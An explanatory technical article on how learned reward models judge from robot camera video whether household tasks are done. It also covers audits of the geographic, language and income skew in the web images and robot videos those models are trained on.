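# Camera-based reward models for home robots in households unlike their training data

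## How a home robot judges from video whether a task is done

Many home robots learn household jobs, such as tidying, washing up and folding laundry, by practising. The robot tries a job, something scores the attempt, and a learning algorithm shifts the robot's behaviour towards whatever scored well. For a long time, people either scored every attempt by watching it or wrote a scoring rule for each task, such as "the bowl is on the plate and the gripper is open". Both methods are slow, and a robot meant to handle hundreds of jobs would need hundreds of rules. So researchers have turned to reward models, which are learned models that use the camera's video to score how well an attempt fulfilled the stated task.

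Most of these reward models start from models that learned to interpret images using pictures from the internet, which over-represent rich, Western and English-speaking places. They may therefore work less well in homes elsewhere. How plausible that is depends a good deal on how the reward model works.

The instruction "put the clean dishes away" can lead to different final scenes in different homes. In an imaginary fitted kitchen, clean dishes go from a rack by the sink into wall cupboards, so the finished job leaves the worktop bare and the dishes out of sight. In an imaginary single-room home, the household washes up in a plastic basin and keeps its dishes on an open shelf beside the rice and the radio, so every dish is still visible when the job is done. A reward model has to match the same instruction to both scenes.

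### What the robot does with the verdict

A policy is the learned program that chooses the robot's movements, and an episode is one recorded attempt by the robot at one task. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm tries to increase. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim as finding the policy π with the largest expected reward:

$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

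Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula mentions dishes. They enter only through r, so when a reward model supplies r, the policy learns whatever raises that model's score. (A reward model whose output is simply yes or no is a success detector.)

Training is the most obvious use of a judgment, but there are three others. A developer can use the scores to select good episodes from a large set of recordings, then train a policy to imitate them. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with unlabelled recordings from a two-armed robot, selecting the 100 best-matching clips for each instruction. It also used the model's success signal to end an attempt or move the robot on to the next stage of a longer job, so that a person only had to reset the scene. A developer can also count successes over many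 episodes to decide which of two policies is better.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that these uses don't all need the same quality of judgment. Choosing among candidates requires only a correct ordering, while a training reward has to stay reliable when a policy is optimising against it. Suppose a judge scores every episode in the single room two points too low. It can still pick out the best attempt in that room, but a robot that stops only at full marks will never stop there, and a filter with one cut-off for both homes will discard most of the single room's good episodes.

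### Matching a picture to a sentence

The simplest design needs no robot data at all. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), meaning a model trained on images and text together. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the result directly as a reward. With **v** for the embedding of the current camera image and **t** for the embedding of the task description, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

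$$R=\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{t}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

For example, the developer writes "clean dishes put away in a kitchen", and the robot moves a plate. The reward goes up if the image after the move matches that sentence more closely than the image before it.

One weakness is that the score also depends on things in the picture that have nothing to do with the task, such as the wallpaper and the light. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second, neutral description. For their simulated humanoid, the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the neutral description is "a humanoid robot". They move the image embedding part of the way toward the line through the embeddings of the two descriptions, which removes some of what is irrelevant to getting from one to the other. They usually don't move it all the way, because the line may not capture everything relevant.

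Experiments by Rocamonde and colleagues give an early hint of the household problem. In a standard toy task, a car must climb a hill. Training on CLIP's reward failed with the usual bare line drawing of the hill, but after they gave the hill and the car realistic textures, the car succeeded every time at most settings of the method. They conjecture that the textured scene is closer to the pictures CLIP learned from. The mechanism is the same between homes, but a line drawing is much further from a photograph than one kitchen is from another, so we can infer little from this about the size of any effect between homes.

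### Asking for a yes or a no

A more flexible design uses a VLM that answers questions in text. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) showed such a model an image or a short clip and asked whether the robot had accomplished the task. They trained the model on episodes that people had marked as successes or failures.

A recent example shows the steps. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, adds the last frame from any other camera, and passes them to the model with the instruction. The model writes no explanation. It produces one raw score for the word "true" and one for "false", $z_1$ and $z_0$, and the program turns these into a probability of success (leaving out two tiny correction terms):

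$$p=\frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T}+e^{z_1/T}}$$

Chen fitted the constant T, set to 0.9, on separate episodes so that the probabilities would roughly match the observed success rate. If "true" scores 0.9 higher than "false", p is about 0.73. In the tests, a p above 0.5 counts as a success. The question is about the end of the attempt, so a plate that reached the shelf and then fell off is a failure.

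Chen notes that video can't settle whether a task is done if the object or its target is out of sight or the clip ends too soon, and that ten frames may miss a brief spill. Dishes on an open shelf stay visible, but in a fitted kitchen the closed cupboard door hides them in the final frame, so the evidence has to come from earlier frames that show the plates going in. This makes the task harder to judge in the fitted kitchen, even though it is the richer home.

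### Grading the ending

Lee and colleagues replace the yes-or-no judgment with a grade from 1 to 5 for the final state of the episode. In simulation, they had found that a policy learned faster from a model trained to grade progress than from one trained to answer yes or no, and people find it easier to label five levels consistently than a continuous scale. Applied to the dishes, their rubric is roughly as follows. A 1 means nothing relevant has changed. A 2 means one plate has moved but most are still in the rack. A 3 means good progress with something major wrong, such as half the dishes on the wrong shelf. A 4 means everything is in the right place except for one minor requirement, and a 5 means all requirements are met.

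The instruction "Put the clean dishes away" doesn't list any requirements. The model has to infer from its training whether to deduct a point for an open cupboard door, or whether cups on a shelf next to a radio count as "away" at all.

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues had to create examples of failure for training. They kept a successful video and changed the instruction. For example, a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Adding real robot trials scored by human evaluators brought the total to 45,072 training examples.

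### Scoring every frame

A grade given only at the end of an episode doesn't show which movement helped. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore have their model, Robometer, output two numbers at each frame, one for progress from 0 to 1 and one for whether the task is complete. They insert a marker after each frame, and the model computes both numbers at that marker using only the instruction and the frames up to that point. With the dishes, progress should rise as each plate goes up and fall if one slips.

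The progress targets are based on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the value t/T, so the frame halfway through the video is labelled as half the task done. The success target is 0 until the task ends and 1 from then on. People tend to keep recording after they finish, so the researchers watched ten clips from each data source and marked where the task ended. Elapsed time is not a sensible measure of progress in a failed attempt, so for those the model gets two videos and learns to predict which one fulfils the instruction better. Some of the worse videos are good ones with a stretch played backwards, which imitates a robot undoing its own work.

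Liang, Lin and colleagues sort reward models into five families by what their output measures. Outcome models estimate whether the task is done or will fail. Absolute Progress models estimate how far along it is, Relative models estimate which of two attempts is better, and Temporal Value models estimate how a given stage is going or how much time or reward is still to come. Hybrid models combine several of these estimates. RoboReward's grade belongs with the Outcome models because it describes how an attempt ended, while image-text similarity falls under Absolute Progress and Robometer is a Hybrid. These categories are modestly useful for choosing a model because the same score can mean different things. A score of 0.7 is a cosine similarity from CLIP, a probability from RoboJev, and the fraction of the task completed from Robometer, so a threshold that suits one is meaningless for the others.

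### Counting the mistakes

Once the score is converted to a yes or no, the judgment can be wrong in two ways. In a false success, the robot judges an unfinished task to be done. For example, it might return to its charger while the dishes are still in the basin. In a false failure, it judges a finished task to be incomplete and might start rearranging a tidy shelf.

Plain accuracy summarizes these errors poorly. If 80 of 100 episodes are successes, a judge that always answers "done" is 80% accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of real successes judged correctly and the share of real failures judged correctly. That judge gets 1 for successes and 0 for failures, which average to 0.50, the same as guessing. The counts below are invented, with 80 successes and 20 failures in each home.

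| Home | Done, judged done | Done, judged not done (false failure) | Not done, judged done (false success) | Not done, judged not done | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted kitchen | 76 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.725 |
| Single room | 40 | 40 | 1 | 19 | 0.725 |

In the fitted kitchen, the judge correctly identifies 76 of 80 successes (0.95) and 10 of 20 failures (0.50). In the single room, it correctly identifies 0.50 of successes and 0.95 of failures. Balanced accuracy is the same in both homes, but the robot in the kitchen often leaves the job unfinished, while the one in the single room often fails to recognize that it has finished. Comparing homes therefore requires both error rates as well as the average. Changing the judge's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so a difference between two homes can partly reflect tuning the threshold in only one of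 them.

### Where the internet pictures come in

When used as a reward model, CLIP judges tasks using only what it learned from internet pretraining. Some models, such as RoboReward, have also trained on robot videos, so their judgments draw on more than one source of data.

The judgment starts with the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained a family of these encoders on WebLI, a web collection of 10 billion images, taking 90% of the image-text pairs from English-language pages and 10% from all others. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) attached a SigLIP 2 encoder to a language model through a small connecting part called the merger. They trained the merger alone at first and then all three parts together, on about two trillion tokens (small units of text or image), with captioned images mostly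 from Chinese and English web sources. Lee and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL on their 45,072 robot examples. They froze the vision encoder, which means they left it unchanged, and adjusted only the layers after it. Chen started from a different vision-language model and froze both the encoder and the merger.

Freezing has a consequence that a line of algebra makes plain. Let E be the encoder, l the instruction, and h everything after the encoder. The verdict on an image x is h(E(x), l). If two scenes x and x′ come out of the encoder the same, then

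$$E(x)=E(x')\;\Rightarrow\; h(E(x),l)=h(E(x'),l)$$

for every possible h. If E gave identical numbers for clean enamel bowls on a shelf and for dirty ones, no amount of further training on robot videos could separate them.

It must be rare for two different images to get exactly the same representation, but some pairs come close. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search of ordinary image collections that found pairs CLIP's encoder represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95), although a second encoder, trained on images without any text, represents them as clearly different (below 0.6).

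Fairly good evidence suggests that detail lost in the image encoder is the smaller part of the problem. An encoder can keep a detail that the comparison with text then misses. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), matching images to captions failed to pick out the scenes containing a red sphere among objects that shared its colour or its shape, yet a simple classifier trained on the same image embeddings could do it. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features inside three VLMs and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to detect whether the evidence for the right answer was present inside a VLM that had answered wrongly. They estimate that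 it was present but unused in 70.0% of errors for a Qwen model and 84.4% for LLaVA, another VLM.

In the remaining 30% or so of the Qwen model's errors (39% on the cautious bound), the encoder did not pass on the evidence. Training the later layers can't fix those errors while the encoder stays frozen. It could in principle fix the rest, given examples that teach the model to use the evidence it receives. Robot videos may not supply such examples for a basin and an open shelf, since Chen's robot training improved the judge on a familiar robot model but not in laboratories the training had not covered. The 70% figure comes from questions about the colour, material or shape of objects, and the split may be quite different for household goods that are rare in the encoder's training pictures.

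Internet data also influences the labels on robot videos, because VLMs helped produce them. Lee and colleagues used a VLM to describe each successful video and, in another pass, to check the altered instructions. About a fifth of Chen's training episodes have labels that commercial models agreed on. If the models all misread the same shelf, the wrong label stays in, and Chen warns that agreement may not remove such shared errors.

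Researchers have used still photographs to measure how encoders of this type handle different homes. *No Filter* (2024), for instance, tests SigLIP models trained on different portions of WebLI. One of its test sets is Dollar Street, which contains 38,479 photographs of household items from 63 countries, each with the household's monthly income. Deciding whether a robot has finished a task with an object is a different job from naming the object in a photograph. When a judge uses a frozen encoder, there is good reason to expect that weaknesses in naming objects carry over to judging tasks, but this is an inference from how the judges are built, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

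## Auditing where the internet images came from

Anyone deploying a reward model would like to know how many of the images used to train its vision encoder show homes like the ones the robot will work in, because the model's scores depend on those images. Web image datasets rarely record where a photograph was taken, so researchers have to estimate it.

The early estimates covered datasets whose labels people had checked. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, examined ImageNet and Open Images, which developers of image classifiers commonly used. They used web-address data and the text around the pictures to find a country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. The United States supplied 32% of these 2 million, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United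 States. China and India, then the two most populous countries, supplied about 1% and 2% of each collection. The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and a classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men as chain mail.

Those two collections are now mostly of historical interest here, because current encoders are trained on far larger collections of captioned web images, with much less human selection. The audits so far suggest that this change hasn't made the coverage more even.

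### Finding a country in a caption

The most thorough recent audit is *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026). It uses captions to locate images because web addresses give noisy clues and software that guesses a location from the image alone mostly specialises in street views. GeoCLIP, one such program, identified the correct country for 20% of 580 kitchen pictures and the correct continent for half.

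Captions have their own difficulties. "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. Take an invented caption, "Bright kitchen in two-bedroom flat, Cambridge, £1,200 a month". The method handles it in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the place name, "Cambridge". If the caption names no place, the model answers "no" and the pair gets no country.
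2. A program looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a gazetteer (a database of place names and the countries they belong to).
3. The language model reads the caption again alongside these candidates and chooses a country. Here the pound sign should help.
4. A separate classifier looks at the image and discards the pair if no kitchen is visible. This step matters because a caption containing "kitchen" may accompany a picture of a tap or a person.

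Basu and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the country labels. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of captions with a known country for which the method finds that country. On 5,000 real web captions that the researchers had labelled themselves, precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.93. They also swapped the name of every GeoNames place with at least 10,000 inhabitants, about 57,000 places, into captions. On these, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.91. Simply searching those captions for strings that match place names gave a precision of only 0.24.

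A third test checked whether the method overlooks poorer places, using 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten low-GDP countries, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan. Precision was 0.95 and recall 0.91, about as good as elsewhere. So if the audit finds few pictures from Africa, a failure by the language model to recognise African place names is not the most likely reason.

The fourth step is a little more worrying. Crowd workers marked roughly 600 images for each type of object, and the researchers trained the classifier on CLIP embeddings of most of them. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88. On kitchens, the classifier scored 0.93 for countries that had supplied training images and 0.88 for five countries that hadn't. On toilets, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The audit may therefore miscount some indoor scenes in places poorly represented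 in the classifier's training images, though an error of that size couldn't produce the imbalances below.

### What the three datasets contain

Basu and colleagues applied the method to 20 common subjects, including kitchens, bedrooms, houses, roads and flags, with up to a million pairs for each subject in each dataset. The datasets were the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned-up release of the LAION web collection), DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%.

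The researchers also looked at Re-LAION captions in four other languages. The table gives the percentage of located captions from each continent, averaged over the subjects, and includes two of those languages for comparison.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | Conceptual Captions | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
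| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 0.2 |

Twelve countries are in the top 15 of all three English datasets, so a supplier who switches between them or merges them will not gain much coverage. Adding Spanish captions brings in South America, but Africa's share is even lower in the Spanish and Hindi captions than in the English ones. "We also trained on other languages" is therefore a weak assurance for a household in Lagos unless the supplier says which languages.

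For eight of the subjects, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the Re-LAION captions with its share of the real things, such as the world's houses. They called a country under-represented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real share. By that measure, 47.5% of countries were under-represented for houses, and 33.8% on average across the eight subjects.

The number of pictures from a country correlates strongly with its total GDP, at 0.82 across the datasets. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that wealthier countries appear more often, but total GDP can be large even where most people are poor. With GDP per head, the correlation in Re-LAION is only 0.22. For pictures of houses, even the correlation with total GDP is weak, at 0.28. The audit is good evidence that countries with small economies are nearly absent, but much weaker evidence about the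 living standards of the people whose homes do appear.

Country labels don't indicate household income, which matters a good deal for a home robot. A kitchen captioned as being in Nairobi could be in a serviced apartment or in a single room with a plastic basin and an open shelf. An audit by country would count both as Kenyan coverage.

A second limitation, which affects kitchens more than most subjects, is that the method can only place captions that name a location. In Re-LAION, 55.1% of all captions don't, compared with 83.0% for kitchens and 84.8% for living rooms. Among the examples from Basu and colleagues, "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary" can be placed, but "Kitchen and dining space" could come from anywhere. The kitchens with a known country may therefore be an odd sample, with many advertisements from businesses that want local customers. Fifteen countries account for 92.8%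 of that sample, so only about 1% of Re-LAION's kitchen captions can be traced to any other country. The true share from those other countries could be higher, since nobody knows where the 83% without a named location come from.

### More pictures without more variety

Suppose a supplier responds by adding a million pictures from an under-represented country. That helps only if the pictures differ from one another. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a collection effectively contains. They compared every pair among N images using CLIP embeddings and put the similarities in a matrix K. With λ₁ to λ_N for the eigenvalues of K/N, the score is

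$$\mathrm{div}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the images are the same and N, the number of images, if they have nothing in common. A set of 100 images with 50 copies of one kitchen and 50 of a completely different one has a score of 2. With 90 copies of the first and 10 of the second, the score is only about 1.4, because the second kitchen is rare.

In Re-LAION, shops had the highest average score within a country, at 16.4, and kitchens and bedrooms had the lowest, at 4.6 each. Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the average rank correlation was a moderate 0.54, and for kitchens it was 0.36. Norway, for instance, has more pictures than Mexico, but they are less varied because they mainly show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

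The score relies on CLIP to measure similarity, so it will understate the variety of unfamiliar kitchens if CLIP represents them as nearly alike. This could partly explain the low score for kitchens, although having many similar showroom photographs on the web would also produce a low score.

### How cleaning changes the mix

Re-LAION and DataComp1B are filtered datasets. Much of the text attached to web images is useless, so dataset builders discard the pairs in which the text doesn't seem to describe the picture. They usually do this by computing the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text, and keeping the pairs that score above a threshold. LAION's English set used a threshold of 0.28, while DataComp kept the best-scoring 30% of pairs.

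*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million raw image-text pairs and compared the data before and after. Before filtering, 35.5% of a random sample had English text. The filter kept 48% of English pairs and 30% of all pairs, which raised English to about 57% of the filtered data, although no one explicitly filtered by language. This is unsurprising because the filter relies on CLIP, which learned from English captions. Websites with non-Western country domains or hosted in non-Western countries also lost a larger share of their pairs than Western ones. Among English pairs, the differences between countries were smaller but did not always disappear.

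These figures don't prove that CLIP rejects a picture because of where it comes from. Hong and colleagues point out that some groups' pictures may come from websites that describe their images better. Either way, the rejected pictures are missing from the dataset, so the effect on its coverage is the same. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category of website, 20 percentage points above the next. This probably favours staged, tidy kitchens over lived-in ones, even within rich countries, but Hong and colleagues did not test that.

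*No Filter* tests what explicit language filtering does to a model by comparing models trained on three versions of the WebLI collection: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the text machine-translated into English. The researchers trained three SigLIP models on each version from different random starting points, using the same amount of computation for all nine. They then tested the models on naming household items in Dollar Street photographs.

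Overall accuracy was 48.5% for the English-only models and 50.0% for those trained on translated global data. This small gain was uneven across income groups and regions. Accuracy was lower in the poorest income group than in the richest, by 32.5 percentage points for the English-only models and 27.4 points for those trained on translated global data. Accuracy rose most in regions such as Africa and South America and fell in North America and Europe. Without translation, global data made almost no difference to overall accuracy (48.8%), probably because the test's labels were in English.

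Developers still have an incentive to filter, because the English-only models scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNet, the benchmark developers most often report. *No Filter* also describes a compromise, in which a model trains on global data first and then for a shorter period on English pairs. One model that spent the last sixth of its training on English pairs nearly matched the English-only models on ImageNet (70.3% against 70.4%) and still recognised more of the world's landmarks (45.9% against 43.8%).

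So dropping other languages widens the gap between rich and poor homes in naming household goods. The evidence on whether quality filters also widen it is mixed. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs and drew three training sets of 5 billion from them. The first was a random sample of English pairs. The second contained English pairs that scored well with CLIP. They selected the third with their own classifier, trained on the unfiltered web data. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model named wrongly after training on 30 billion examples, including repeats. Incomes are monthly and in dollars. The regional figures use GeoDE, a set of about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, which people in six world regions took for the dataset.

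| Group | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under 200 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 |
| Income 200–685 | 55.3 | 56.6 | 51.2 |
| Income 685–1,998 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| Income over 1,998 | 34.3 | 37.8 | 32.7 |
| Africa | 7.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Americas | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| East Asia | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Europe | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| South-East Asia | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
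| West Asia | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

The CLIP filter raised errors in every income group, and most in the richest homes, where they rose by 3.4 points, against 0.8 in the poorest. The 0.8-point rise may well be noise, because the CLIP-filtered model was slightly ahead in the poorest group at an earlier checkpoint (20 billion examples). The other filter reduced errors at every income level, but least in the poorest homes. On GeoDE, however, the same filter increased errors in every region, by 2.0 points in Africa and 0.3 in Europe.

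Wang and colleagues conclude that quality filters can harm cultural diversity. Their results on naming a photograph's country support this much more clearly than their results on household goods. With ten labelled examples per country, the model trained on random English pairs named the right country for 27.5% of Dollar Street photographs, compared with 17.2% with the CLIP filter and 12.2% with the other filter. For a household robot, the safest reading is that the choice of filter matters and its effect on poorer homes has to be measured case by case.

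Collecting more data without a quality filter isn't a dependable remedy either. When Wang and colleagues went from 10 billion to 100 billion distinct pairs in all languages, their mid-sized model's accuracy at naming a photograph's country rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. But the gap between the richest and poorest homes in naming objects barely changed, going from 29.8 to 30.4 points for that model and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the largest.

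### What to ask when the data is secret

Basu and colleagues could run their audit because all three datasets are public. Many commercial models are trained on data that nobody outside the company can inspect, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to them. A deployer can still ask the supplier for summaries of the training data, most of which the supplier can provide without releasing any images.

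An audit starts by establishing which vision encoder the judge contains and whether the supplier changed it during robot training. If the supplier did not train the encoder, the remaining questions are for whoever did. It is then reasonable to ask for each language's share of the encoder's training data before and after filtering. Wang and colleagues say that company policy prevents them from releasing their data, but they publish such shares for the unfiltered collection: 35.4% English, 0.046% Swahili and 0.036% Telugu. The SigLIP 2 paper also discloses the split between English and other pages in its data. These are precedents to cite if a supplier says that such a list would reveal too much.

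A deployer should also ask how the supplier filtered the data, including which model scored the pairs, what languages that model had learned from, and where the supplier set the threshold. Pass rates by language, country domain and type of website, as Hong and colleagues calculated them, would be even more useful. They would show whether the supplier started with few pictures from a region or had them and threw them away. The second problem is much easier to fix. The deployer should also ask about the order of training, given what *No Filter* found about finishing on English.

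Basu and colleagues have released their code, so a supplier could run the same audit internally and share only the counts. For a home robot, the useful counts are for kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and toilets, since an average that includes flags and beaches would hide the problem. The supplier should also report the share of captions that name no place, because a claim to cover 150 countries means little if it rests on a sixth of the kitchen pictures.

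If the supplier declines all this but gives access to the encoder or its embeddings, the deployer can run a test from *No Filter* without seeing any training data. The idea is that an encoder trained on pictures from many countries should keep the details that distinguish them. The deployer takes 5, 10 or 25 photographs per country from Dollar Street or GeoDE and passes them through the encoder. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix X, and a matrix Y marks the correct country in each row with a 1. A linear classifier W then comes from one calculation, where λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large:

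$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

For a new photograph with embedding x, the predicted country is the one with the largest entry in xW. With ten GeoDE photographs per country, the English-only encoders in *No Filter* got 16.4% right, and those trained on all languages got 26.3%. The two sets of encoders scored almost the same on household naming, so this test detects a difference in training data that household naming does not.

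The score depends heavily on the size of the encoder. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the smallest model got 28.6% on this task and the largest 52.5% after training on the same 100 billion pairs, so a supplier's encoder should be compared only with others of similar size. A good score also isn't evidence that the encoder recognises what is in the home. The model trained with Wang and colleagues' own classifier was the worst of their three at telling which country a Dollar Street photograph came from, but the best at naming the object in it at every income level.

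## Auditing the robot videos, first-person videos and home layouts

A reward model's vision encoder learns what household objects look like from web pictures, and the layers after it learn what a finished task looks like from video. Lee and colleagues, for instance, built RoboReward's training examples from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot datasets from many laboratories, and RoboArena, a set of human-scored trials that also supplies test data. A deployer therefore has video data to audit as well as web pictures. There is far less video data, so a single missing type of home can leave a larger gap in its coverage.

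The robot videos come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while the robot's cameras record. These recordings are scarce because each hour ties up a robot and an operator, and only a fraction of the result seems to be useful for training (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). First-person (or egocentric) video shows someone doing a chore with their own hands, usually through a camera on their head. It costs much less but doesn't show a robot.

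### Which homes the main collections cover

*Ego4D* (2021) is the best-known attempt at wide coverage, with 3,670 hours of daily-life video from 931 people who wore cameras in 74 places across nine countries, including India, Rwanda and Colombia. According to Ego4D's website, about 70% of the participants volunteered their age, gender, country of residence and occupation. The website does not list income or type of home among these details. Occupation is only a rough guide to income within a country, and it is a poor guide when comparing participants from nine countries.

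EPIC-KITCHENS covers fewer places in more detail. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) had 32 people film everything they did in their own kitchens for three days. Fifteen of them lived in Bristol, eight in Toronto, eight in Catania and one in Seattle. They were of ten nationalities, which made their cooking varied, but not necessarily their kitchens. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that the enlarged version, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, has 100 hours of video from 45 kitchens, but *OSCAR* (2026) still lists only four cities. *OSCAR* uses these videos and robot recordings to train a model that predicts what a robot's actions will do.

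| Collection | Where | Homes | Income or layout recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 74 places in 9 countries | 931 people, no count of homes | Neither (age, gender, country and occupation for most) |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 4 cities in Europe and North America | 45 kitchens | Neither |
| Open X-Embodiment | Differs by dataset | No single count | Differs by dataset |
| DROID | North America, Asia and Europe | 564 scenes, not all in homes | Scenes only, not households |
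| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | No list of countries | About 100 | Neither |
| HIW500 | Southeast Asia, countries not named | All recordings in real homes | Neither |

Homes are harder to count in the robot collections. Open X-Embodiment includes more than 40 datasets with written instructions, and some show only a table top in a laboratory, so counting the homes requires checking each dataset. DROID, a large set of recordings of one type of robot arm, covers 86 tasks in 564 real scenes, but a scene may be only one corner of a room. *Training Household Robots* (Stevens, 2023) describes a smaller dataset with 216 settings in 22 homes, or about ten per home. At that ratio, DROID's 564 scenes would fit into fewer than 60 homes. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trained its π0.5 model (2025) partly on about 400 hours of mobile robots working in about 100 homes.

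BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) is unusual because it put a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, into real homes outside the West. Operators steered it through more than 500 hours of chores. The homes are in "Southeast Asia", which could mean Singapore or rural Laos, and the metadata BitRobot lists for each episode consists of language labels, episode information and camera settings. The tasks include restocking a fridge and moving a pillow to a sofa, so at least some of the homes had this furniture. These recordings could be enough to show that a reward model fails in some homes, but without labels for country, income and layout, a tester can't tell which of these caused the failure.

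Developers usually advertise hours, which say little about variety. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 has about two hours per kitchen. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a public release of 5,025 hours from 44 robots at five sites, which is about a thousand hours per site. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports 532 hours of real-robot data from four household settings: a folding station, a washer, a sofa and a laundry basket. One setting often dominates, too. If $p_i$ is the share of the recordings from setting i, a simple measure of the effective number of settings is

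$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The folding station supplied 14,600 of roughly 32,500 recordings and the basket only 3,400, so the four settings are equivalent to about 3.2 equally represented ones. A supplier that keeps an anonymous home number for every episode can calculate the same figure for homes in a few minutes.

### Layout is a bias of its own

Two families with the same income on the same street can have homes that look very different on camera. One might cook at a worktop in a separate kitchen and the other on a low stove in the yard. Country and income don't capture these differences, and a collection can unintentionally exclude some layouts.

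For EPIC-KITCHENS, Damen and colleagues told participants to start recording just before they entered the kitchen, stop before they left, and be alone there the whole time. Each rule has a good reason, but a one-room home has no separate kitchen to enter, and few people in a crowded home can be alone in the kitchen.

The same videos give a little evidence about how vision encoders treat layout. *Egocentric zone-aware action recognition across environments* (2024) sorted frames from them into four groups using only the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Sinks from different kitchens were grouped together, and so were stoves. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that an encoder can recognise a work area in a kitchen it hasn't seen. But all of those kitchens were in the same few Western cities, and the result doesn't show whether an encoder would group a plastic basin on the floor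 with the sinks.

The next table shows how six features of a home could change the images a reward model receives. These effects are inferred from geometry and household routines, not from measured reward-model errors.

| Layout | Camera angle | What hides the task | Visible sign of a finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room for everything | The robot can't back away, and bed, stove and shelf share one frame | Furniture and bedding | Dishes stand in order but stay in view |
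| Floor-level or outdoor cooking | Steeply downward, with sun and shadow outdoors | Steam, smoke and the robot's own arms | The flame is out and the pot is off it, with no dial to read |
| Shared bathroom | Close up, often from the doorway | Doors, curtains and other users | The household's soap and bucket are gone, while the neighbours' remain |
| Storage without doors | Straight on, much as with a cupboard | Items at the front of the shelf | No door closes, so only the arrangement changes |
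| Low light | Unchanged | Shadow, grain and blur | Clean and dirty, or wet and dry, look alike |
| Crowding | Wherever people leave room | People and stacked belongings | Someone may move the objects again before the clip ends |

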